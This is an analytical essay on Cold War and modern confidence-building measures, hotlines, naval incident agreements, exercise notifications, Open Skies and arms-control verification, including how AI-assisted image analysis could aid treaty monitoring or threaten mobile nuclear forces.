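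John F. Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. IAI's *Just GRIT and Bear It* also credits George H. W. Bush with using the approach. In September 1991 Bush announced the withdrawal of many short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. Both successes came when the other side already had strong reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Soviet and American leaders, and in 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with thousands of nuclear weapons spread across its republics.

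### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Gorbachev made his most famous concession in a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever happened in arms control talks, and promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991.

Gorbachev knew he had a credibility problem. In the Politburo minutes for late December (National Security Archive, 1988), he recalled critics who complained that Moscow had offered "many nice words" but had not withdrawn a single tank. He said the cuts had undermined their argument.

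The choice of units made the gesture harder for an aggressor to copy. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* reported that the six divisions made up more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev also promised to remove assault-landing and assault-crossing troops, which NATO saw as particularly offensive. A Soviet leader planning to invade West Germany would have badly needed these units. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), Moscow also said it would let foreign observers and journalists watch the withdrawal, which made a fake one riskier.

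A British minister told Parliament a week later that, even after the cuts, the Warsaw Pact would have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about 3 times (Hansard, 1988). That margin let Moscow make a bigger gesture than most states could safely make, but it also gave sceptics a reason to wait. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation asked whether Moscow would destroy the 5,000 tanks it was withdrawing, store them, or just station them further back.

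Some members of the incoming Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide NATO, according to RRCHNM's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. President-elect Bush met Gorbachev on the day of the speech and said he needed "a little time to review the issues". The National Security Archive (2008) argues that this caution lost at least a year of possible arms reductions.

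### Different people notice different signals

Ronald Reagan was already convinced before the troop cuts. Six months earlier, in Moscow, he had said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses more than 30,000 archival documents from three periods to trace how he and other officials reached their judgements.

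Some costly Soviet actions impressed Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, including the start of the troop withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. But Reagan also relied heavily on his impressions from four summits with Gorbachev, from which, by the usual theory, he should have learned little. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. When some of them received exit permits, he took this as a sign of good faith, although letting them leave hardly weakened Soviet power.

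Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, saw the same events and didn't change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had accepted exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted and had withdrawn from Afghanistan, but that neither step meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly by Soviet weapons. They treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo found that analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

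Neither personal impressions nor military indicators are a reliable way to judge a rival's intentions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Britain's military chiefs focused more on German rearmament, but in April 1938 they had estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war actually began.

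Yarhi-Milo attributes the pattern to selective attention. Leaders remember vivid personal encounters and interpret events through what they already believe, while intelligence organisations trust the military data they specialise in collecting. An AI system that counts tanks more accurately would therefore mostly help the analysts. It might have shown them sooner that Gorbachev was keeping his promise, but it would probably not have changed the mind of Weinberger, who thought the withdrawals irrelevant to Soviet aims.

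### A shared simulation

Ngô Di Lân proposes a more direct use of AI in *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Leaders could share AI-driven simulations and visualisations with other governments to explain a policy's effects and the intentions behind it. In Ngô's example, Cambodian leaders could share a realistic visualisation to show that the Funan Techo canal, which worries other countries on the lower Mekong, would do little harm to the ecosystem downstream.

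A Cambodian government that expected the canal to cause serious harm could also share a simulation. It could choose assumptions about rainfall and dry-season flow that made the canal look harmless, and better graphics would make the result more persuasive without making it more accurate. The simulation is therefore close to the first row of the table, where both types send the signal equally often.

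Cambodia could make the offer more credible by handing over the model, the engineering plans and the river data. Vietnamese hydrologists could then run the model with their own assumptions and later compare its forecasts with river measurements. A government with something to hide would hesitate to allow that. But the reassurance would come from letting Vietnam check, so a conventional hydrological model might work nearly as well.

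Simulations are even less useful for judging intentions. Some Vietnamese researchers have worried that the canal could let warships travel inland from the Gulf of Thailand, and no model of water flow can show whether Cambodia would allow this. A simulated military exercise that ends peacefully can't reveal intentions either, because its designers chose the ending.

### The promise of human control

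In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government can readily check whether the other is keeping to this, because the evidence lies in software, procedures and training that both keep secret. Even an inspector who watched an officer at a launch console could not tell whether that officer would ever overrule the computer's advice.

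An aggressor could also sign the statement sincerely, since it too wants to decide for itself when to launch its missiles. The statement is therefore almost no evidence that either country is a security seeker.

The 2024 statement is better evidence on the narrower question of automation. Neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so their interests align on this point. But a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may still want retaliation to go ahead without them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union secretly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose. The 2024 statement constrains both governments slightly, because the discovery of such a system would now be more embarrassing.

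The two countries returned to the subject when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that China, in its account of the meeting, affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". In its own account, the United States announced a dialogue on what it called superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that the arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. The incident channel could still produce more convincing signals than the promise of human control, because a government that used it to admit a serious failure in one of its military systems would be giving its rival information it would much rather keep secret.

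## What confidence-building measures achieved before AI

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has many predecessors. Between 1963 and 1992, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies agreed on a hotline, rules for their navies, notice of military exercises, inspections and observation flights. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) describes the European measures as a way of conveying "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". The record of all these measures, in which people did the monitoring and explaining, is the longest available test of whether more information calms a rival.

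### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, encrypted messages between Washington and Moscow travelled by telegraph or radio, with delays throughout. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to create a direct link between their leaders. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly. The governments chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because a telephone call could lead to an angry outburst or a bad translation.

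The hotline was for moments when a government could see that something alarming had happened but didn't know why. If the other side could explain an accident within minutes, the explanation might arrive before the government, assuming the worst, ordered retaliation.

The Moscow-Washington hotline had its first real test in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reconstructs the episode from the archives. Neither the Soviet nor the American leader used the line during the three weeks as the crisis built. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, sent the first message on the day the fighting began, and the line carried 20 messages over the next six days.

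The hotline worked as intended on 8 June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Johnson could have sent the same message if it were false, but neither leader wanted the aircraft mistaken for an attack, and Soviet ships in the area could see where they went.

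Two days earlier Johnson had used the hotline to complain about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel. Moscow asked the crews of its own ships, who had seen no sign of this, and the Soviet press stopped making the accusation. Kosygin never told Johnson, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

On 10 June Kosygin warned Johnson over the hotline that if Israel did not stop fighting, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson made no threat in his reply and reported that Israel was about to stop, but he also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The war ended that day.

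Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had instructions to find out how the Americans would react if Moscow intervened. He asked over lunch, when the leaders had nearly finished their hotline exchange. If that exchange had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide whether to intervene before he had the answer.

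The longest delays in 1967 also had little to do with the equipment. On 6 June, about ten hours passed between the Politburo's decision on a message and its transmission.

### Rules for navies

Before 1972, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. A captain's recklessness could look like a decision by his government, and a collision could give both governments a reason to escalate. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed at the Moscow summit in May 1972, dealt with this risk.

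FAS lists the main obligations as avoiding collisions, staying out of the other navy's formations, avoiding manoeuvres in busy waters and keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where on the high seas they could go. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met once a year to review them. The negotiations took two sessions of nine days. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs' practical approach and the lack of political attention.

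Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012). US-Soviet relations were improving then anyway, so the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 are a better test. In spring 1980, the USS Harlan County went to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days and then two more incidents, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

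The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with violations. The American delegation went but declined the usual sightseeing and lavish hospitality, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

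John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, was a critic of arms control, but in 1983 he said that the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, it stopped. The Americans in turn changed the way their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment ended.

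The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) has been less effective when one government wants an encounter to frighten the other side. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew very low past the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records that officers from the two navies still held their annual review in Moscow that June. The officers could discuss safe distances, but they could not settle whether Moscow wanted American destroyer crews to feel unwelcome in the Baltic.

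### Announcing exercises

On land, the main fear was a surprise attack disguised as an exercise. An army preparing to invade has to gather troops, fuel and bridging equipment near the border, and so does an army rehearsing for war. Warsaw Pact forces finished large exercises shortly before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The United States, Canada and 33 European states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce their largest military exercises in advance. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold for announcing exercises and added compulsory observers and inspections. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, went further. None of the three was legally binding.

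| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Land exercises to announce** | Over 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Observers from all participants** | Voluntary | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared units |
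| **Soviet or Russian territory covered** | 250 km from the European borders | As far as the Urals | As far as the Urals |

Under the Stockholm rules, a state also had to announce exercises of more than 40,000 troops in a calendar issued the year before, and exercises of more than 75,000 two years ahead. If an aggressor ignored these rules, its neighbours would know months before an attack that something was wrong.

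The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) let a government that doubted another's compliance request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The other government had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons, but could not delay the visit by doing so. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars, but they could not enter closed military installations. In August 1987, American inspectors used these rules to visit a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

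Notice of an exercise, like any other signal, is useful only if an attacker is less likely to give it. Ling (2012), in *Confidence-building measures*, models this as a trade-off between what a state could gain by exploiting a rival and what it would lose in an accidental conflict. A state holding a real exercise gives up some secrecy to make an accident less likely, but a state planning an attack benefits much more from surprise.

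Suppose that 2 per cent of large troop concentrations are preparations for an attack, that states announce 95 per cent of their real exercises, and that attackers announce 30 per cent of their build-ups to make them look routine. By Bayes' rule, an announced concentration has a 0.6 per cent chance of being an attack, and an unannounced one has a 22 per cent chance. Notification rules therefore reassure neighbours most of the time and alarm them when there is good reason for alarm. If states hold half of their real exercises without notice, however, the chance that an unannounced concentration is an attack drops to about 3 per cent, and neighbours learn almost nothing from the lack of notice.

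### How governments got round the rules

Both sides looked for loopholes from the start. The Helsinki rules required notice of "manoeuvres" but only encouraged it for "movements". Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, describes cables from 1976 in which American officials proposed classifying Reforger, the annual rehearsal for reinforcing Europe, as a movement so that they would not have to announce it. A State Department paper from 1977 called the Soviet approach to notification "vigorous", but treated it mainly as a Soviet attempt to gain bargaining advantage. The department made the usual mistake that the spiral model describes by discounting the behaviour that the rules were meant to encourage.

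In 1981, during the Solidarity crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops would take part. Western governments worried about an invasion. *Undermining a measure of confidence* (Hughes, 2021) examines how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017. NATO studied the forces on display, but their size and equipment seldom made it more afraid. It became more afraid when Moscow appeared to break the notification rules, a system Hughes calls a tripwire, because it took this as a sign that Moscow was not committed to rules at all.

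The biggest loophole was in the Stockholm text and survived in the Vienna Document. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state only has to announce it when it starts, and has to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. Armies have good reasons to test their readiness this way. But on 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops, and the next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament.

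Russia also kept its declared numbers low. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers from every participating state. Western estimates were several times higher because they included drills that Russia described as separate.

The Vienna Document also let a state worried by unusual military activity demand an explanation within 48 hours and then call a meeting. Ukraine tried this in February 2022, asking Russia about the troops gathering near its border and in Crimea. Russia didn't answer and stayed away from the meeting. It had already turned down a Latvian request to inspect an area near Ukraine, citing the pandemic.

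Many governments could count the Russian battalions by then, partly from commercial satellite photographs, so better image analysis would have added little. They lacked a believable explanation, and Russia had none to give. Its silence was still informative, since a government holding an ordinary exercise could easily have reassured its neighbours.

### Open Skies

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 34 countries eventually joined the Open Skies Treaty, which opened for signature in 1992 and took effect in 2002. By 2020 its members had flown more than 1,500 missions.

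Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country that wanted to fly over another had to give at least 72 hours' notice and submit a route after its crew arrived. The route could cross any part of the host country, including military bases, and the host could object only for flight safety reasons. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

The treaty required the cameras' resolution to be no finer than 30 centimetres, which means roughly that objects closer together than that would blur into one. This was enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry but hid most technical details.

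The members certified the equipment together, because none would have accepted a government's own assurance that its camera respected the limit. Experts from every member could spend up to a week examining an aircraft and its sensors, and then watch it photograph test patterns on the ground. They used the results to calculate the lowest height at which each camera was allowed to operate. Resolution gets coarser roughly in proportion to height, so a camera that could distinguish details of 20 centimetres from 1,500 metres would have to stay above about 2,250 metres to meet a 30-centimetre limit. The host country inspected the aircraft again before each mission and sent its officers along on the flight.

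Both countries received a copy of the pictures, and any other member could buy one. American satellites could already see more than the treaty cameras, but Washington kept most of their pictures secret, and a rival or a doubtful ally could dismiss the few it released as doctored. It was hard to dismiss a photograph that way when it came from a jointly certified camera with the host's own officers on board. The treaty also gave smaller countries without satellites evidence they could not have collected themselves.

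Certification also caused disputes. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve the digital cameras on a new Russian aircraft, then changed its mind within days. Digital cameras are harder to inspect than film cameras because software can alter the images. Two governments sharing an AI system to interpret those images would have much more software to check.

The Open Skies Treaty broke down over access. In 2014 Russia began limiting flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also refused flights close to Georgia's breakaway regions, which it recognises as independent states, and in 2019 it kept an observation flight away from a major military exercise. The United States restricted some Russian flights in return. American critics also said Russia was using its flights to map American infrastructure.

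The Trump administration withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. European allies had urged it to stay because they valued the shared flights more than Washington did. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures to the Americans. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Whether the measures reduced conflict

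Some critics called confidence-building measures "arms control junk food", Blackwill and Legro reported in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, while some enthusiasts assumed that any proposal was a good one. Darilek (1998) treats the European measures as a clear success. Cold War Europe did avoid war, but nuclear deterrence and the division of Germany may have been enough to prevent one without the measures.

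*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, catalogues 303 measures among 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. It defines the measures broadly enough to include alliances and international organisations, and scores each from one to five for its expected effectiveness, with higher scores for more costly commitments. The Incidents at Sea Agreement scored three.

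These scores are based on the texts of the agreements, so they measure what states promised, not whether they kept their promises. The catalogue also lists no end date for most agreements, so one of these would still count as active even if both sides had abandoned it.

Even perfect data would leave a selection problem, because states choose when to sign agreements. Imagine 100 pairs of rivals. Relations are improving in 50 pairs and getting worse in the other 50. The chance of a crisis in the next few years is 10 per cent for each improving pair and 30 per cent for each worsening pair. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening pairs sign an agreement, crises will follow in 14 per cent of the pairs that signed and 26 per cent of those that didn't. The agreement would appear to have nearly halved the risk of a crisis even if it had no effect.

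The bias can also make useful measures look useless if the most dangerous rivalries produce the most agreements, much as hospitals can look harmful because sick people go there. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. According to a review of Winkler's history of naval incidents, published by Air University, the two navies also cooperated partly because of political tension.

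The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna addressed this problem more directly than most in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), a study of ceasefires after wars between states. She compared how long peace lasted, controlling for factors such as how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. Peace lasted longer where the two sides had agreed on demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees or joint commissions to settle disputes. This is the best statistical evidence that such arrangements have some effect. However, demilitarised zones and peacekeepers are stronger measures than a letter announcing a military exercise, and unmeasured differences in how much each side wanted peace could still explain part of the result.

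*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) studied 43 arms control negotiations and found that agreements lasted longer when they included confidence-building measures among a wide range of terms. Nelson credited intrusive inspections and data exchanges with the durability of the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2007, however, and it withdrew in 2023. An agreement can also last for decades without making war less likely.

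Modest agreements have lasted best. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that narrow bilateral agreements to announce missile launches have been durable and successful. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries have reason to keep such agreements, because mistaking a test launch for an attack could start a war that destroys them both, and announcing a test reveals very little.

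### Whether trust came first

The argument that these measures created trust relies largely on events in the late 1980s. For decades, Soviet leaders had rejected foreign inspectors as spies. After the Stockholm Document took effect in January 1987, officers from each alliance began to walk around the other's exercises and talk to its commanders. That December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required much more intrusive inspections. By the time Gorbachev announced his troop cuts in 1988, Western governments had been checking what the Soviet army was doing for nearly two years.

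Gorbachev's new policy could also account for the inspections, the missile treaty and the troop cuts, without any of them causing the others. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, and delegates spent eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the talks. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) attributes the later progress partly to the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev in November 1985. A substantial agreement looked possible only in the late summer of 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections.

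Archival work further supports the sceptics. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that the European measures persuaded either alliance of the other's peaceful intentions. Each side negotiated to see as much as possible while revealing as little as possible, so the openness was incomplete. The negotiators also treated confidence and security as the same thing, which led them to focus on what the rival's forces could do rather than what its government wanted. The rules changed too slowly to keep up with new weapons.

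In *冷战时期美苏建立信任措施实践述评*, a review of the American and Soviet experience, the Chinese scholar Ge recommends that governments first build trust by cooperating in other areas. This assumes that confidence-building measures need some trust to begin with, but the naval agreement suggests that they may not need much. In 1980 American and Soviet officers had no reason to trust each other's governments, but both sides wanted to avoid a collision, and they had a scheduled meeting where they could raise complaints.

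Gorbachev's decision is therefore the most likely reason for the Stockholm inspections, but the inspections still gave NATO governments information that his speeches could not. The measures helped governments that wanted to reassure their neighbours, but had little influence over those that didn't.

The Stockholm Document also bound some pairs of states that had joined for reasons other than their relations with each other, which reduces the selection problem. Greece and Turkey both took part, yet they twice came close to war in crises that did not begin with a misread exercise. The first was in March 1987, less than three months after the rules took effect, over drilling for oil in the Aegean. They agreed on their own confidence-building measures the following year, but nearly fought again in 1996 over two uninhabited islets.

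## Why more transparency can make a state less secure

The Stockholm inspectors of the 1980s could not enter closed military installations, and the Open Skies countries certified each other's cameras to ensure that the images were not too detailed. Governments insisted on these limits because information that proves a state is keeping its word can also help a rival defeat it. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how someone might attack it. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and it is the main reason to doubt that more information always reduces tension.

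### Why no level of access may be enough

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the usual explanation for this rarity, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state could remove the suspicion by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. Any cheating would come to light at once, so neither side would need to trust the other.

They model a state that might arm secretly and a rival that watches it. A simplified version is enough to show why the two may fail to reach a deal. Suppose the watched state gains *G* if it arms without detection and loses *L* if its rival catches it, which happens with probability *t*. Cheating does not pay as long as

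*t* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The watching state must also prefer to keep the deal, which is worth *D* to it. Breaking the deal, by attacking or by building up its own arms, is worth *W*(*t*). This value rises with *t*, because the access that catches more cheating also exposes more weaknesses. The watched state is safe only while

*W*(*t*) ≤ *D*

If *G* is 3 and *L* is 2, the rival has to catch at least 60 per cent of cheating. Suppose that its satellites alone catch 40 per cent, that the deal is worth 6 to it, and that breaking the deal is worth 4. If each ten percentage points of detection added by inspections raise the value of breaking the deal by 0.5, inspections are safe up to a detection rate of 80 per cent, so any rate between 60 and 80 per cent will work. If each ten points raise it by 2 instead, the safe limit is 50 per cent, so no level of access satisfies both governments.

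If AI raised the satellites' detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the two states would not need inspections. But if it let the rival extract more secrets from each inspection, it could turn the first case into the second.

The trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers quickly, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its military stocks were so low. Inspections would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would have seen how little a British promise of protection was worth.

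In Iraq the trade-off contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. He had good reason to worry about inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

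Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, the United States could have verified that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This probably overstates the case, because inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered presidential palaces, yet the United States invaded the following March before they had finished.

### How AI changes monitoring

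In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) examines how new technology affects the trade-off between transparency and security. The effect depends on what a state can observe without its rival's help, how well it can prove the limits of what it collects, and how easily the rival can hide things.

AI helps most with the first factor, unilateral monitoring. Intelligence agencies collect far more satellite imagery than their analysts can examine, and AI can search it for particular vehicles or buildings. The satellites will pass overhead with or without a treaty, so using their pictures to check compliance creates no new danger for the watched state. Vaynman therefore expects AI to make agreements without inspections easier to reach. Her main reservation was that image-recognition systems made strange and unpredictable mistakes. These systems have improved a great deal since 2021,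 but identifying objects correctly is harder when a rival is trying to fool them.

The second factor, which she calls demonstrable control, matters once a state lets monitors in. A host can decide which rooms a human inspector enters, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control, because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

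AI is worse than either because the host cannot tell what a neural network will extract from the data it is allowed to see, or which seemingly harmless details will matter when combined with other sources. The monitoring state could reveal how its software works, but that could expose methods it may also use in other military systems. The explanation would also be incomplete, because even the state's own engineers cannot fully explain what the network does.

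The third factor, concealment, can help a deal by letting states protect legitimate secrets from inspectors. It can also hinder a deal by letting states hide violations, which gives their rivals reason to demand more access. AI makes it easier to produce satellite images with invented roads and buildings. Researchers have also made AI misread road signs by putting stickers on them, and one suggested at a 2019 colloquium that an adversary might similarly make AI mistake a tank for a delivery truck. Vaynman thinks these methods would help cheats more than honest states. A fake might only need to go undetected for a few days to hide a missile test or a troop movement.

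A state's efforts to demonstrate control can also make it easier for a rival to conceal things. If the state proves exactly what a sensor can see, the rival also learns what the sensor can't see. In 1979 American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of their reconnaissance satellites and could use them to hide violations of SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers.

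Overall, Vaynman judges that AI will make arms control agreements less likely, except for those that states can check from outside. She suggests that cameras and human eyes may remain the standard tools because both sides understand what these tools can do.

### Missile silos and biotechnology

How much access a deal needs also depends on what it limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other things.

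| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Missiles in silos: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: states can accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology: a "dead zone", where a deal needs inspections that states consider too risky |

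Long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The United States wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

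Vaynman and Volpe credit the rockets for the change, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both were probably necessary, because a satellite has to be good enough to see a silo, and the silo has to look different from a civilian launch pad. AI can help analyze satellite images, but it can't help much if military and civilian activities look the same.

Inspecting biotechnology plants for weapons work often risks exposing trade secrets. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To find out which, inspectors would have to enter factories full of trade secrets. Partly for this reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. Daley adds that disputes over export controls and biodefence research also blocked one.

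Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. Their pattern fits the record, but the most favourable category contains only two cases, long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology. They place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian software look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states should agree on how they use AI rather than on what AI they may have, but violations would then become visible only after they had done damage.

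### Counting missile launchers and finding them

Nuclear missiles carried on large lorries are among the hardest weapons to monitor. States move them around so that a rival cannot destroy them all in a first strike, but this also makes it difficult to check how many there are. Vaynman suggests that more imagery and automatic recognition could help solve this old problem of treaty monitoring. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how similar tools could help an attacker target the launchers.

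Verifying a treaty takes less accurate surveillance than a disarming first strike. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers and a state secretly keeps 120. If its rival's surveillance has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, a single survey will find about 108, and about 98 per cent of the time it will find more than 100, which exposes the violation. Now suppose the state complies and has only 100. A rival that destroyed every launcher it found would still leave about ten for retaliation. If the surveillance had a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, only one would survive on average, and 37 per cent of the time none would.

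In principle, then, surveillance could be accurate enough to verify the treaty but not to support an attack. But the watched state does not know whether its rival can find 90 or 99 per cent of its launchers. The calculation also assumes that each launcher's chance of escaping detection is independent of the others'. If AI discovered a radio signal that all the launchers gave off, it might find them all at once.

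Better analysis of satellite data can create a new threat even without a treaty, though Vaynman is right that using satellites to check a treaty does not. She considers unilateral monitoring the most promising use of AI in arms control, but it may also be what most frightens a state that depends on mobile missiles.

### Whether AI threatens second-strike forces

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sets out both sides of this dispute and says there is not yet evidence to settle it. On land, drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined the drones' images with other intelligence in nearly real time. At sea, sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and AI could help decide where to search for them.

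An attacker that finds a launcher still has to hit it. Sending the location to a weapon and getting the weapon there takes time, and the launcher can move in the meantime. A lorry-mounted launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. Even after ten minutes the area would be about 140 square kilometres, far too large for a conventional warhead to cover. The attacker would have to track every launcher until impact, while the other side tried to hide them.

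Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones are small, have limited power, and communicate poorly through water. Horowitz doubts they could track submarines reliably in real time, and monitoring even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

These obstacles concern batteries, communications and the speed of weapons, so better algorithms alone will not remove them. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research, and AI has beaten that forecast by decades. Mobile launchers therefore look less safe than submarines over the next several years, because finding them depends more on processing information.

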